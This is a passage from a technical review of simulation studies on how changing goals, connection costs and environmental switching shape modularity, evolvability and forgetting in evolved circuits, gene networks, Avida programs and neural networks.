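Changing goals did not make circuits modular when Kashtan and Alon switched among unrelated ones. Modular circuits also lost their modularity within tens of generations when the goal stopped changing and selection slightly favoured small circuits. In one pair of examples from Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, a circuit evolved under a fixed goal has 10 gates and a modular one has 11. Once the goal stays the same, being easy to rewire is no longer an advantage, and even one extra gate can be enough for selection to disfavour a modular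 design.

The retina result is weaker than the circuit result. Its normalised score of 0.35 is well above 0.15 but closer to the random average than to the maximum. But the retina result is more relevant to neural networks, and it is the one later researchers have mostly tried to repeat.

### Why would a moving target be easier to reach?

Switching goals made evolution faster as well as changing the circuits. This is surprising because evolution had to keep abandoning what it was working towards. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, studied the effect in several simulated systems, starting from random genomes. They defined the speed-up as

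S = T_fixed / T_switching

where each T is the median number of generations needed to reach a perfect solution. The 2005 results amount to a speed-up of about 6 for the circuits and 7.5 for the retina networks. In the later study, the largest speed-up for NAND circuits was about 95, although the uncertainty was large, at 45 in either direction.

Switching goals sped up evolution more when the goals were harder. For logic circuits, the speed-up S grew roughly as T_fixed to the power 0.7, where T_fixed is the time taken under a fixed goal. A goal that takes ten times as long as another under fixed conditions therefore has about five times the speed-up, and takes only about twice as long with switching. The team proposed that a population under a fixed goal gets stuck on a local maximum, where every small change lowers fitness. A new goal changes which mutations are beneficial and can move the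 population off that maximum.

That explanation is hard to check in a system with so many possible circuits, but the 2009 model is simple enough to solve exactly. The "organism" is a table of weights that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The squared error of its outputs lowers its fitness, as does a small constant ε times the sum of its squared weights. The model has no population. The weights move uphill in fitness, faster where the slope is steeper.

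With two inputs, the first output is ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are weights. Two goals alternate. Under the first, the inputs are (1, 1) and the output should be 1, so any weights with

a + b = 1

will do. Under the second, the inputs are (1, −1) and the output should again be 1, which requires

a − b = 1

Each goal has a line of solutions, and the two lines meet only at a = 1, b = 0. This is the modular solution, in which the first output does not depend on the second input.

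Suppose the weights start at a = 0, b = 3. Under the first goal, a + b moves quickly from 3 to 1 while a − b hardly changes, so the weights move to about (−1, 2). When the goal switches, a − b moves quickly from −3 to 1 while a + b stays near 1. After only two goals, the weights are close to the modular solution, (1, 0).

If the first goal never changes, the weights reach (−1, 2) just as quickly, but then they move slowly along the line of solutions. All points on this line give the right output, so the only remaining slope comes from the small penalty on the weights. The gap between a and b shrinks at a rate of 2ε, while the error under the current goal shrinks at a rate of 2(2 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the gap shrinks about 200 times more slowly than the error. The weights settle at a = b = ½, where the sum of their squares, (½)² + (½)², is half the modular solution's 1² + 0². The non-modular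 solution is therefore fitter under a fixed goal, and a modular organism drifts towards it if the goals stop changing.

The model also explains why unrelated goals fail. With three inputs, the solutions to each goal form a line in three-dimensional space, and two random lines almost never cross. When the goals switch, the weights move back and forth near where the lines are closest, which is usually a poor solution to both. If two non-modular goals happen to share a solution, evolution speeds up because the solution is shared, but the result is not modular because that solution is not modular.

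This explanation applies only to a limited extent to the circuits, because no circuit can satisfy both G₁ and G₂. In the model, a single set of weights can satisfy both goals perfectly, so the organism eventually has nothing to re-adapt. Kashtan and colleagues partly addressed this difference with a version of the model in which the two goals needed slightly different modules. The weights first became modular and then moved back and forth between the two nearby solutions. Speed-up required the goals to switch slowly enough for the weights to move between these solutions, but too quickly for them to drift towards the non-modular optimum. The model also has no local maxima, so it does not test the team's explanation for circuits.

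### A charge for every connection

Even if switching goals can produce modules, natural modules may have another cause. Biologists don't know how often real environments change in modular ways, or whether they change fast enough for this to happen. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler explanation, that selection for less wiring might produce modules even if the task never changes. Evolution might favor less wiring because connections in a brain take material to build, energy to use and time to carry signals.

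The experiment used the retina task with the goal fixed at "an object on both sides". Networks had up to three hidden layers of 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Populations of 1,000 evolved for 25,000 generations, in 50 runs with a connection cost and 50 without. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, with the hidden neurons placed to make this sum as small as possible. The algorithm took the cost into account only 25% of the time, so performance remained more important.

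| Median or share of runs | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, raw Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The Q values are not normalised, so they can't be compared with Kashtan and Alon's. Networks evolved with a connection cost also had fewer connections, and Clune and colleagues found that even random networks tended to be more modular when they had lower connection costs. Some of the increase in Q may therefore reflect sparse wiring rather than a useful division of labour. The third row is better evidence, because it shows that the modules often matched the two halves of the task. Also, 39% of the runs with a cost, and none of those without, produced one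 neuron that correctly answered the left-hand question and another that correctly answered the right-hand one.

A network with such a pair of neurons can switch goals easily. Each neuron outputs about 1 for yes and −1 for no. If both feed the output neuron through weights of 1, and the output neuron adds a constant of −1, its total is positive only when both answers are yes. A single mutation that raises the constant to 0 changes "both" to "either", because one yes then gives a total of 0, which counts as a yes in this experiment. At the mutation rates that Clune and colleagues used, about 20 of 1,000 offspring would have this mutation in the first generation.

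All the networks in the last two rows of the table had perfect scores before the goal changed, so the slower ones were not worse at the original task. But the connection cost still applied after the change, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in speed came from modular structure and how much came from continued selection for low connection cost.

Several controls support the idea that the connection cost caused the modules. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, but replacing the cost with a random number that selection tried to maximise did not. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modular networks either, so selection against connections seems to have been necessary. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the eight inputs, so that the two halves of the image were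 no longer separate in space, the median Q was still 0.35.

The 2009 model also had a penalty, but it worked against modules because it applied to the squares of the weights, so two weights of ½ were penalized less than a single weight of 1. A penalty per connection favors modules instead, since the modular solution uses half as many connections. But it doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. When both inputs always equal 1, an output can read either of them equally well, and the penalty doesn't favor the connection that the next goal will need. Similarly, when Clune and colleagues used a task with no separate parts, in which the network had to judge the whole image at once, the connection penalty still increased Q, although by less than in the modular task.

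Connection costs and changing goals can also work together. When Clune and colleagues switched goals in the retina task, the best switching rates produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did with a fixed goal, and slower rates produced less. Combining a connection cost with switching goals produced the most modularity. A cost might therefore create the first modules, which changing goals could then strengthen.

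### One network with two jobs

Neither explanation covers networks that have to do different things without any genetic change. In a developing animal, for example, the same genes control the growth of wings and legs. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) argue in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* that this requirement can produce modules by itself.

They simulated networks of ten genes, each either on or off. At every step, a gene switched on if the influences of the genes that affected it had a positive total, and off otherwise. Selection first favoured networks that settled into a certain pattern of active genes. After 500 generations, it began to favour networks that could also settle into a second pattern when they started from different conditions, and this goal then stayed the same. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

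Over the next 1,500 generations, modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and in longer runs it stayed high for at least another 10,000 generations. In one example, raw Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the network split into two groups, the five genes that kept their state and the five that changed. Selection removes connections between the two groups because they tend to be harmful. For example, a gene that sometimes switches off can disturb a gene that depends on it and must stay on.

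In the most informative control, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner made all ten genes differ between the two patterns. Every population still evolved a network that could produce both, but modularity did not increase. Adding a second pattern was therefore not enough to increase modularity, because some genes also had to change together while others stayed the same. When they added a third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups, the networks became more modular again.

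Under modularly varying goals, adapting to each switch requires a mutation. In the gene networks, one genome produces either pattern, depending on the conditions it meets. A forager that learned during its lifetime which food was good would be more like the gene networks, since its inherited network would have to support both responses. If the same mechanism applies, selection might separate the parts that learning changes from the parts it doesn't, such as steering. But Espinosa-Soto and Wagner did not test neural networks or learning, and they leave open how well their result extends to other kinds of network.

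The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in nature. Bacteria that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable environments, as Kashtan and Alon's idea predicts. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that bacteria in changing environments also switch genes on and off as conditions change, which their own explanation requires.

Researchers have suggested other causes of modularity, including protection against forgetting old skills. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews several. Copying genes and then letting the copies diverge can create modules without any selection for them. Selection for robustness can favour modules because they stop damage from spreading. The review also describes a later study by Kashtan's group in which environments differed from place to place instead of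 over time. Networks in that study became highly optimised but not modular, unless some populations went extinct and left places for others to colonise. Modules then helped the colonisers adapt quickly.

### Have other researchers repeated the result?

The best published support from outside Kashtan and Alon's group comes from Clune and colleagues, who included runs with changing goals as a comparison. They used the same retina task with a different evolutionary algorithm, and modularity rose as Kashtan and Alon had reported, provided the goals switched fast enough.

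In an informal attempt in 2022, a small team working part-time for about ten weeks evolved networks on the retina task, but the networks were non-modular under both fixed and switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not make them modular. The team did not copy the original selection method exactly or try the logic circuits, so the failure does not refute the 2005 study. It does suggest that the effect depends on details that a general explanation of modularity should not need.

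The team suggested an explanation for its result: if the same two goals keep recurring, evolution may find a tangled network that is easy to switch between those two and no others. Such a network would do as well as a modular one under this schedule. Drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subgoals, so that almost none comes up twice, would fix this. It would also bring the experiment closer to testing whether a population can adapt to goals it has never met, which *Facilitated Variation* addresses with modularly varying environments. But the team acknowledged that its search might instead have been unable to find the modular networks.

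Another informal experiment applied this remedy to networks trained by gradient descent. Each image contained two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. Some networks learned to output the sum, x + y, while others learned to output ax + by, where a and b were nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten passes through the training data. For the last ten of the 100 passes, a and b were both 1, so the two groups finished on the same task.

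If a network has a separate part for each digit, changing one digit should change little of its activity. The experimenter replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed relative to the overall size of that activity. The score was about 0.68 for networks with a fixed goal and 0.55 for those with changing goals, a reduction of roughly 20%. There were only about four runs of each kind, and in one or two other runs with changing goals the network failed to learn anything. The experimenter was also dissatisfied with the measure.

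*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* describes how to define and measure modularity as an open problem, and compares grouping neurons by what they respond to with grouping them by their effect on the output. Counting connections can also mislead, because two connections may cancel each other out, or a weak one may carry the crucial signal. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested artificial networks whose structure was modular from the start and found that the modules did not, in general, take on separate functions. A high Q in a gradient-trained network would therefore not show that the network had divided its task into parts, and an experimenter would still have to test what each module does.

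## Do populations that face change become better at evolving?

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits that could switch from one goal to the other when just two connections changed. The algorithm scored circuits only on their performance on the current goal, not on how easily they could switch. Selection can still favour evolvability, because lineages that adapt quickly after each change of goal are more likely to survive.

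Suppose 1,000 foragers all eat only red items, and red is food. Half of them have flexible networks, and one in 1,000 of their offspring has a mutation that makes it eat blue items instead. The other half have rigid networks, and only one in 100,000 of their offspring has such a mutation. While red is food, the two halves score the same. When blue becomes food instead, the flexible half produces a blue-eater about every two generations and the rigid half about every 200, so the first blue-eater has a 99% chance of being flexible. Its descendants then take over. They inherit almost all of its wiring, so mutations can probably switch their offspring back to red just as easily when the foods swap again.

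Flexible networks may have a drawback. If more mutations affect what a network does, more of them can do damage. Suppose this makes the ratio of flexible to rigid foragers fall by 2% per generation, starting from equal numbers:

| Generations before the foods swap | Flexible foragers left out of 1,000 | Chance that the first blue-eater is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 99% |
| 30 | 353 | 98% |
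| 300 | about 2 | 19% |

Very frequent swaps don't help the flexible foragers either. Even if a blue-eater's descendants double every generation, they need about ten generations to fill the population. With a swap every three generations, they are still rare when blue becomes poison again. Selection for evolvability should therefore be strongest at an intermediate rate of change, and that rate depends on the size of the population, the supply of useful mutants and the fitness lost by being flexible.

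### New goals made from familiar parts

In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon measured this kind of evolvability in circuits of up to 12 NAND gates and in simulated RNA molecules that had to fold into a target shape. They evolved populations of 5,000 circuits or 500 molecules for 100,000 generations. Some populations had a fixed goal, while others had a goal that changed every 20 generations but always combined the same kinds of parts. One circuit goal was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), and the alternatives replaced one XOR with EQ, which gives 1 when its two inputs match. The RNA target had three folded loops, and each alternative opened one of them.

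After a few thousand generations, populations with changing goals often re-adapted to a familiar goal within one generation. They usually needed only one or two mutations, although about half of a circuit's outputs had to change. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about 12 times as many generations and five times as many mutations to reach the same goals.

The team traced the fast changes to a few positions in the genome, which it called genetic triggers. A mutation at one of these positions switched a whole module between two ready-made states. Mutations in these circuits also affected other modules less. On a scale where 1 means that every output changes, the average effect was 0.01, compared with 0.04 in circuits evolved under a fixed goal.

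Floreano attributed his robots' fast re-adaptation to variety in the population. That cannot explain these results, because the populations with changing goals had less genetic variety than those with a fixed goal. They adapted quickly because of the mutants that each individual could produce.

In a harder test, the team set a goal that no ancestor had faced, mixed equal numbers of genomes from the two kinds of population, and let them compete. When the new goal combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, descendants of the genomes evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% with RNA. When one part was itself new, such as an AND in place of an XOR, they took over in about 70% of circuit runs, but RNA populations with a history of change adapted no faster than the others. On randomly chosen goals, the two kinds of circuit were equally likely to take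 over.

The circuits were therefore better prepared only for goals that divided the same way, with one part for x and y and another for w and z. Like the modularity of Kashtan and Alon's circuits, this advantage soon disappeared when the goal stopped changing and small circuits scored slightly better.

Fast switching does not require modules. The team found pairs of non-modular goals with solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations evolved to switch quickly between these goals but adapted very poorly to any new goal. The informal team that failed to evolve modular retina networks had suspected that its own networks were also switching between solutions a few mutations apart.

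### How many mutants suit the other environment?

The genomes within one or two mutations of a given genome form its mutational neighbourhood. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) examined these neighbourhoods exhaustively in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, using Avida, a virtual world in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each program had 100 instructions, and copying errors produced about one mutation for every ten offspring. The world held up to 22,500 programs.

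Programs could earn extra processing time, and so copy themselves faster, by performing logical tasks such as AND. Each of the two environments, A and B, penalised the tasks that the other rewarded. The programs could not sense which environment they were in, and no program could do well in both. A population therefore had to re-adapt by mutation after every switch.

Kumawat and colleagues evolved 20 populations under each pattern of change for about 30,000 generations. They then took the most common program from each population, made every possible mutant with one or two changed instructions, which came to over three million, and counted those that were perfectly suited to the other environment:

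| Pattern of change | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| A and B alternate about every 30 generations | about 45,800 |
| A and B alternate about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Random rewards, redrawn about every 30 generations | 16 |
| No change | 1 |

(The switching rates here follow the paper's methods section, but one sentence in the paper reverses their order.) The difference between random change and no change was not statistically significant. The same environments therefore had to return for frequent change to help, just as Kashtan and Alon's goals had to share subgoals.

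The 45,800 mutants are about 1.5% of those tested. Each generation, a population of this size produces about 2,000 offspring with exactly one mutation. If 1.5% of those suit the other environment, about 30 suitable programs appear every generation, even before the environment switches.

The surviving lineages fit this estimate. Kumawat and colleagues traced the ancestors of each final program and measured how soon after a switch the lineage had a genome perfectly suited to the new environment. The median was 3 updates (Avida's unit of time) when the environment switched every 30 generations, and 19 when it switched every 300. A generation lasts about 10 updates, so the suitable mutant must often have existed already or appeared almost at once. However, these figures cover only the ancestors of the final programs, and the rest of the population would have taken longer to catch up.

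Kumawat and colleagues describe these lineages as living on a boundary. On a map of all possible genomes, with neighbours one mutation apart, some regions would contain programs suited to A and others programs suited to B. Where two such regions touch, a single mutation can turn a program suited to one environment into a program suited to the other. Moving to a boundary did not seem to harm the programs much, since those with more mutants suited to the other environment did not have significantly more mutants that failed to reproduce. The drawback in the forager example is therefore possible but not inevitable. Populations that had evolved with a switch every 30 generations also adapted faster than the others when Kumawat and colleagues tested them at different rates.

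### A second route through the mutation rate

A population can also become more evolvable by mutating more often. In a second set of experiments, each program inherited its parent's mutation rate with a small random deviation. In a constant environment, the rate fell from 0.001 per instruction to a median of about 0.000007. When the environment switched every 30 generations, the rate ended at about 0.0009, so change mainly stopped it from falling. Populations that began at 0.0001 ended at about 0.00002 in a constant environment and 0.0002 in a changing one. Because the final rates still depended on the starting rates, they had probably not settled after 30,000 generations.

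A standard explanation for why selection might keep a high mutation rate is that these programs reproduce without sex, so a program that acquires a useful mutation also passes on the rate that helped produce it. When few useful mutations remain, a high rate mostly does damage. Kumawat and colleagues leave open whether this or some other process kept the rates high in their experiments.

The two routes to evolvability helped with different problems. Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved programs to a new environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations. Among programs from the fixed-mutation-rate experiments, past patterns of change made no significant difference. Having thousands of mutants suited to the old alternative environment did not help them evolve the ability to do new tasks.

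Programs whose mutation rates had evolved did differ. Those from the environment that switched every 30 generations reached a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for programs from an environment that switched every three generations. To test whether the mutation rates caused these differences, Kumawat and colleagues gave the evolved rates to programs from the fixed-rate experiments, and the same differences appeared. When they gave the ancestor's rate to programs that had evolved their own, the differences disappeared.

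In most neuroevolution, the experimenter chooses the size and frequency of mutations, so a population can benefit from a higher mutation rate without any history of change. But it needs that history to evolve genomes whose mutants often suit a returning task.

In further runs with fixed mutation rates, the effect of the mutation rate depended on how often the environment switched. When it switched every 300 generations, higher mutation rates reduced the number of mutants suited to the other environment, probably because selection then favoured programs that mutations could not easily disrupt. When it switched every 30 generations, that number rose with the mutation rate to a peak at about 0.0018 and then fell.

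### When change is too harsh

Change can also be so severe that a population has little opportunity to evolve anything else. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) compared benign and harsh cycles in Avida, with 50 populations in each condition. Performing one task, XOR, always made a program run 8 times as fast. Performing another, EQU, made it run 32 times as fast during one half of each cycle, which lasted about 30 generations. During the other half, EQU earned nothing in the benign condition and made the program run 32 times slower in the harsh one. In a control condition, the rewards never changed.

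Under harsh cycles, descendants of a single successful mutant repeatedly replaced the rest of the population. These sweeps happened 88 times on average, compared with 21 under benign cycles and 18 in the control. Each sweep reduced the variety in the population. But the programs accumulated many disabled pieces of code that had once helped to perform EQU. Their mutants were more likely to lose the ability to perform EQU, and those that lost it were more likely to regain it with one further mutation. Benign cycles had the same effects to a lesser extent.

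Canino-Koning and colleagues suggest that the disabled code acts as a reserve, but their own analysis supports this only weakly. The amount of active and disabled code together predicted about 47% of the variation in how easily programs regained EQU, and most of that came from the active code. Mutations can more easily disable or restore a task that occupies more instructions.

In the second half of the experiment, programs could also earn a small bonus for each of 75 new tasks. When the old cycles continued, populations under benign cycles discovered more of these tasks than populations under harsh ones and performed many more of them by the end. But the benign populations did not perform significantly more than the control, so the experiment is stronger evidence that harsh change hindered adaptation to new tasks than that benign change helped it.

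The rewards explain much of the difference. Each new task made a program only 1.2 times as fast, so a program would need 19 new tasks to make up for performing EQU in the punished half of a harsh cycle. A program that had gained several new tasks but still performed EQU would lose to one that had dropped EQU in time. When Canino-Koning and colleagues stopped the harsh cycles, the populations that had faced them started slowly but caught up with the control, which suggests that the continuing punishment, rather than lasting damage, had held them back.

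Populations that fail to adapt to one change may be less likely to adapt to the next. *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells* (Cuypers, Rutten and Hogeweg, 2017) simulated cells that had to keep two internal chemicals at constant levels while the outside supply of one varied more than a hundredfold. Conditions also changed drastically every 1,000 generations. Over 14,000 generations, 52% of populations in one set of runs and 75% in another failed at least once to re-adapt before the next change. After a failure, 55% re-adapted to the following change, compared with 93% after a success. Cuypers and colleagues think the failing cells had lost gene regulation that was hard to evolve again.

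In the lineages that kept up, re-adaptation took fewer generations and fewer mutations over time. The share that needed only changes to single genes, without copying or deleting any, rose from 10% to 50%. These improvements apply only to the survivors, because Cuypers and colleagues left out the lineages that failed. The plasticity that cells evolved under more frequent changes took much longer to appear. The best rate of change also depends strongly on the system. A change every 1,000 generations was enough to increase evolvability in these cells, whereas in Avida a switch every 300 generations was much less effective than one every 30.

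All these simulations change the environment for the whole population at once. In *Plasticity and evolvability under environmental variability*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier consider niches at different latitudes, where individuals are selected by fitness but compete only with others in the same niche. They note that an earlier proposal, which held that the evolution of evolvability requires a variable environment and a large population, had not considered competition within niches.

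If the foragers' food is blue in the north and red in the south, blue-eaters can survive in the north without competing against southern red-eaters. When the southern food changes to blue, northern migrants can move in, so the population doesn't have to wait for a mutation. This would reduce the advantage of flexible networks. But if the foods swapped everywhere and migration was rare, each niche would still depend on its own mutants.

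### Does the result hold for other pairs of environments?

Most experiments on evolvability use a single pair of environments, so their results could depend on the pair. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs in one system. Each simulated organism was a row of 22 cells with the same network of genes. The genes raised or lowered one another's activity and responded to signals from neighbouring cells. One gene's activity across the row and over successive steps formed a two-dimensional pattern, and fitness measured how closely this pattern matched a target.

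Petak and colleagues made the targets with cellular automata, simple rules that turn each cell on or off according to the previous states of that cell and its two neighbours. They applied 15 rules to seven pairs of starting rows, so the two targets in a pair came from the same rule but different starting rows. Each organism received the starting row of the current target. Its gene network could evolve to produce only the current pattern, or to follow something like the rule itself and produce both. Populations of 1,000 evolved for 10,000 generations, and the target switched every 300 generations.

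Switching generally raised average fitness, but the fitness of the best organism rose for some pairs and fell for others. Petak and colleagues suggest that switching leads populations to wider peaks, where mutations do less harm. For example, a population on a narrow peak might contain one organism with a fitness of 1 and many mutants at 0.6. A population on a lower but wider peak might have a best fitness of only 0.9 but a higher average, because most of its mutants are at 0.85.

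A closer study of 15 pairs supported this explanation. Mutations changed an organism's pattern less if it had evolved in a switching environment than if it had evolved in a constant one. This seems to contradict *Facilitated Variation*, in which circuits evolved under a fixed goal were more robust. The results may differ because the circuit analysis used only populations that had found a perfect solution. Once a population has solved the problem, it can drift for many generations towards genomes that mutations rarely harm. In Petak and colleagues' runs, however, many constant environments left populations on imperfect, narrow peaks.

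Populations also coped with the switches differently depending on the pair of rules, even though the switching rate was always the same. With rules 50 and 70, populations evolved developmental plasticity, so one genome produced the right pattern from either starting row. Some of these genomes even did so from starting rows that none of their ancestors had encountered. With rules 54 and 30, organisms were fit for only one target at a time, but a growing share of their offspring were fitter than the parent right after a switch. These are the flexible foragers described earlier. With many other pairs, evolvability did not increase by any of Petak and colleagues' measures.

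The rate of change alone therefore can't determine whether populations evolve plasticity or fast re-adaptation. Plasticity also needs a useful cue, which the starting row supplied here. In another set of runs, the two targets in a pair came from different rules but shared a starting row, so the organism had no cue to which target applied. Average fitness still rose, while the best fitness generally fell slightly.

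### Why random pushes were more reliable

Kashtan and colleagues proposed that switching goals speeds up evolution by moving populations off local peaks. If that were the whole explanation, moving a population in any direction should have a similar effect. Petak and colleagues tested this on 15 targets. Every 300 generations, they either added a large random mutation to every connection in every organism or spent three generations selecting for a random pattern. The extra mutations immediately lowered fitness, but for 13 of the 15 targets, both average and best fitness then rose further than in undisturbed populations. Selecting for random patterns gave very similar results.

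The targets that gained most from these pushes were not the ones that gained most from switching, so escape from local peaks can't fully explain the effect of switching. Petak and colleagues suggest that a second target can be deceptive, because it repeatedly selects for the same thing, and genomes that are good at it may be a poor starting point for the first target. A random push that leaves a population in a bad place does little lasting harm, because the next push will probably move it elsewhere.

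Under rule 122, for example, the population evolved a near-perfect solution for one target, but almost none of the mutations to that solution changed its fitness for the other target, so selection had almost nothing to act on. Under rule 54, many mutants of the evolved organism scored higher on the other target, so the population could improve immediately.

Switching helped more in pairs where mutants of the evolved organism varied more in their fitness for the next target. This variation accounted for about half of the differences in how much switching helped. The evidence is suggestive at most, because Petak and colleagues found the relationship only after leaving out the two rules that had produced plasticity, and after several other explanations had failed.

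Populations that receive random pushes also have an advantage in this comparison, because they spend at least 99% of their generations evolving towards one target, while populations with two targets spend only half their time on each. Extra time is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since fitness had generally levelled off by the end of the runs. Random pushes are therefore a sensible choice for an engineer who wants a better solution to one fixed task. However, under random pushes, selection does not favour genomes that can switch to a particular second task.

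### From programs and genes to neural networks

Only one of the experiments in this group used neural networks. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, evolved controllers for a cart that had to keep two hinged poles upright. Each network had five sensory neurons, ten recurrent internal neurons and one motor neuron. Its 171 weights and biases stayed fixed during life. The slope and friction of the surface varied between trials, as did the starting positions and speeds.

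Milano and colleagues then tested the evolved networks on 1,000 new sets of conditions. With the best settings for each schedule, networks that had evolved on one fixed set of trials scored about 659, where 1,000 is perfect. Networks that met a new set every generation scored about 710, and those that met a new set every 100 generations scored about 760. In a separate comparison, intervals from 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well.

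This is good evidence that moderate change can improve evolved neural networks, but the experiment measured how well the networks immediately worked in new conditions, not how quickly their descendants adapted. Lineages that met a new set every 100 generations accumulated more changes in their weights and behaviour than the others, and lineages that changed more tended to perform better. That resembles the wider exploration in Petak and colleagues' gene networks, but it isn't evidence that useful mutants became more common.

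The gene networks are the closest substitute for neural networks. At each step, Petak and colleagues calculated the genes' new activities roughly as

pₜ₊₁ = σ(Wpₜ)

p is the list of activities, W is the table of connection weights, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps every activity between 0 and 1. A simple recurrent neural network does the same calculation, and mutations added random numbers to some of the weights. So the results on peaks and deceptive targets could plausibly carry over to small networks with fixed weights. But the patterns the genes had to produce are very different from a robot's behaviour, and the organisms received no rewards to learn from during their lives.

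Avida programs, logic circuits and RNA are better evidence for the general mechanism, because selection between lineages needs only inheritance, mutation and a task that returns. A network's ability to evolve a useful neighbourhood also depends on a suitable boundary, which Kumawat and colleagues warn may not exist in every system. Such a boundary existed in Clune and colleagues' retina task, where changing a single constant could switch a network to the other goal.

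How the algorithm mutates networks also matters. Avida can change one instruction and leave the other 99 alone. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues used adds noise to every weight at once, so it can't change a single weight without disturbing the rest of the network. To find out whether a changing task has made these networks more evolvable, an experimenter would have to mutate them with the same algorithm that evolved them and count how many mutants do well on the other task.

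## Do evolving networks keep old skills when the task changes?

Foragers can lose a skill within a lifetime or over generations. Suppose a forager learns in summer that red is food, then learns about the winter foods with the same weights. The new learning may overwrite the old, so the forager has to relearn red next summer. Foragers with inborn behaviour don't forget in this way, but the skill can still disappear from the population as it evolves. After blue has been food for fifty generations, there may be no red-eaters left.

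Neural networks that learn one task after another have a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task wipes out most of what the network learned for an old one. Evolving networks can forget within a lifetime, depending on which weights the learning rule changes, or across generations, depending on which genomes selection keeps.

### Remembering last summer's food

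Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied forgetting within a lifetime. Their simulated animal met four foods every summer and four different ones every winter. In each season, two foods chosen at random for each life were nutritious and the other two were poisonous. A season lasted five days, and the animal met each of that season's foods once a day. A life lasted three years.

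The network had one input for each of the eight foods, plus one for reward and one for punishment. It had hidden layers of 10, 4 and 2 neurons, a single output that determined whether to eat, and at most 150 connections. A neuromodulated Hebbian rule changed the weights during life. Evolution determined the wiring and which neurons were modulatory. Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 evolutionary searches that selected for performance alone and 100 that also selected for fewer connections. Clune and colleagues had produced modules with the second method. Each search had a population of 400 and ran for 20,000 generations.

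A perfect animal scores 1, and one that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5. An animal that eats each poisonous food once every season, then avoids it until the season ends, scores 0.90. If it makes these mistakes only in its first summer and first winter and remembers them afterwards, it scores about 0.97. Memory is therefore worth only about 0.07 to an animal that learns this quickly. The median scores were:

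| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal life | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Learned weights reset at every change of season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In a normal life, the connection cost raised the score by 0.16, more than twice what memory could add for a fast learner. In the runs in the second row, Ellefsen and colleagues gave the plastic weights new random values between seasons, so no network could remember anything. This lowered the score of the networks with a connection cost by 0.03, roughly what their memory had added. It raised the score of the other networks by 0.13, so their old weights must have been interfering with new learning. The connection cost seems to have helped mainly by reducing this interference, and to a lesser extent by preserving old knowledge.

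In a direct test, evolved networks learned about winter foods for 50 days and then summer foods for 20. Networks with a connection cost remembered more about the winter foods and also learned more about the summer foods than networks without one. Ellefsen and colleagues compared only the best 50 runs of each kind, because a network that never learned the foods would show no forgetting.

It is less clear that modularity was responsible. The connection cost raised the median modularity score Q only from 0.20 to 0.25, but it cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5. Performance was correlated with both, and Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse wiring may reduce forgetting by itself. The argument that modularity reduces forgetting also requires separate modules for summer and winter, which the networks did not have. Instead, some networks had the reward and punishment inputs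 in a separate module from the food inputs. This happened in 31% of the runs with a connection cost and 4% of those without.

### A separate learning signal for each season

In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) tested the effect of confining learning about each season to a different part of the network. Their networks had layers of 5, 12, 8, 6 and 2 neurons. Three of the five inputs described the food in both seasons, so the seasons could interfere with each other from the first layer. The other two inputs carried feedback, one for summer and one for winter, and each season had its own output.

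Every neuron had a position on a plane. Two point sources, one near the left edge of the network and one near the right, released a learning signal that spread outward, as some chemicals do in the brain. The left source was active only in summer. Its value was 1 after the animal ate something nutritious and −1 after it ate something poisonous. The right source did the same in winter. The signal faded with distance and stopped 1.5 units from its source. As in ordinary neuromodulation, its strength at a neuron multiplied the Hebbian change in that neuron's incoming weights. In summer, neurons beyond the left source's range received no signal, so their incoming weights could not change.

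At the end of every season, Velez and Clune switched learning off and tested whether the network knew the right response to every food in both seasons. Each life had six seasons, but the animal had not yet met winter at the end of its first summer, so without luck it could pass at most five times in a life, or 400 times in 80 lives. The median network with diffusing signals passed 395 times, or 381 times if it had also evolved with a connection cost. The median network with ordinary neuromodulation passed 84 times. Those passes were luck, because the same foods happened to be nutritious in both seasons in 14 of the 80 lives, and passing all six tests in each of those lives gives 84.

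Velez and Clune also recorded which weights changed. With diffusing signals, the connections that came to handle each season changed during that season. With ordinary neuromodulation, learning about one season also changed connections needed for the other.

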